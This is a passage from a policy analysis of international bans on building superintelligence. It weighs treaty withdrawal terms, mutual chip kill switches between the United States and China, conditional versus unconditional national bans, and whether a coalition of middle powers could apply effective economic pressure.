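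Members could also leave. Canada withdrew from Kyoto in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. Middle powers have no comparable leverage over the superpowers, apart from stopping new supplies.

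### Which design is better than acting alone

For the United States or China, a conditional ban is clearly better than an unconditional one. It removes most of the strategic loss that makes banning alone unattractive, provided it names the rival and each country can check on the other. An American president would also give up very little by signing one, so a refusal would suggest that fear of China was not the only obstacle.

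Britain would gain less from making its ban wait for other countries. An unconditional ban would do it little harm, apart from possible American retaliation, while a conditional one would send a weaker signal and leave automated research legal in the meantime. Britain would do better to ban superintelligence and automated research now and make only costlier measures, such as limits on compute, wait for other countries. Making every measure conditional makes sense mainly if the government expects serious retaliation.

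A joint ban by middle powers would have to include South Korea and the Netherlands, and preferably Japan, to be much better than a British ban. Those countries would need yearly compensation and some way to deal with losing American protection. Without them, a coalition could have 30 members and still not delay superintelligence at all, though it might have more influence in negotiations than Britain would alone.

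Even with them, economic pressure would probably work only for a limited time. ControlAI's plan concedes that a superpower might accept complete isolation if it thought superintelligence was close and would bring total victory. A coalition would have to form while the leading countries still doubted that, which is also when voters in its member countries would find the economic cost hardest to justify.
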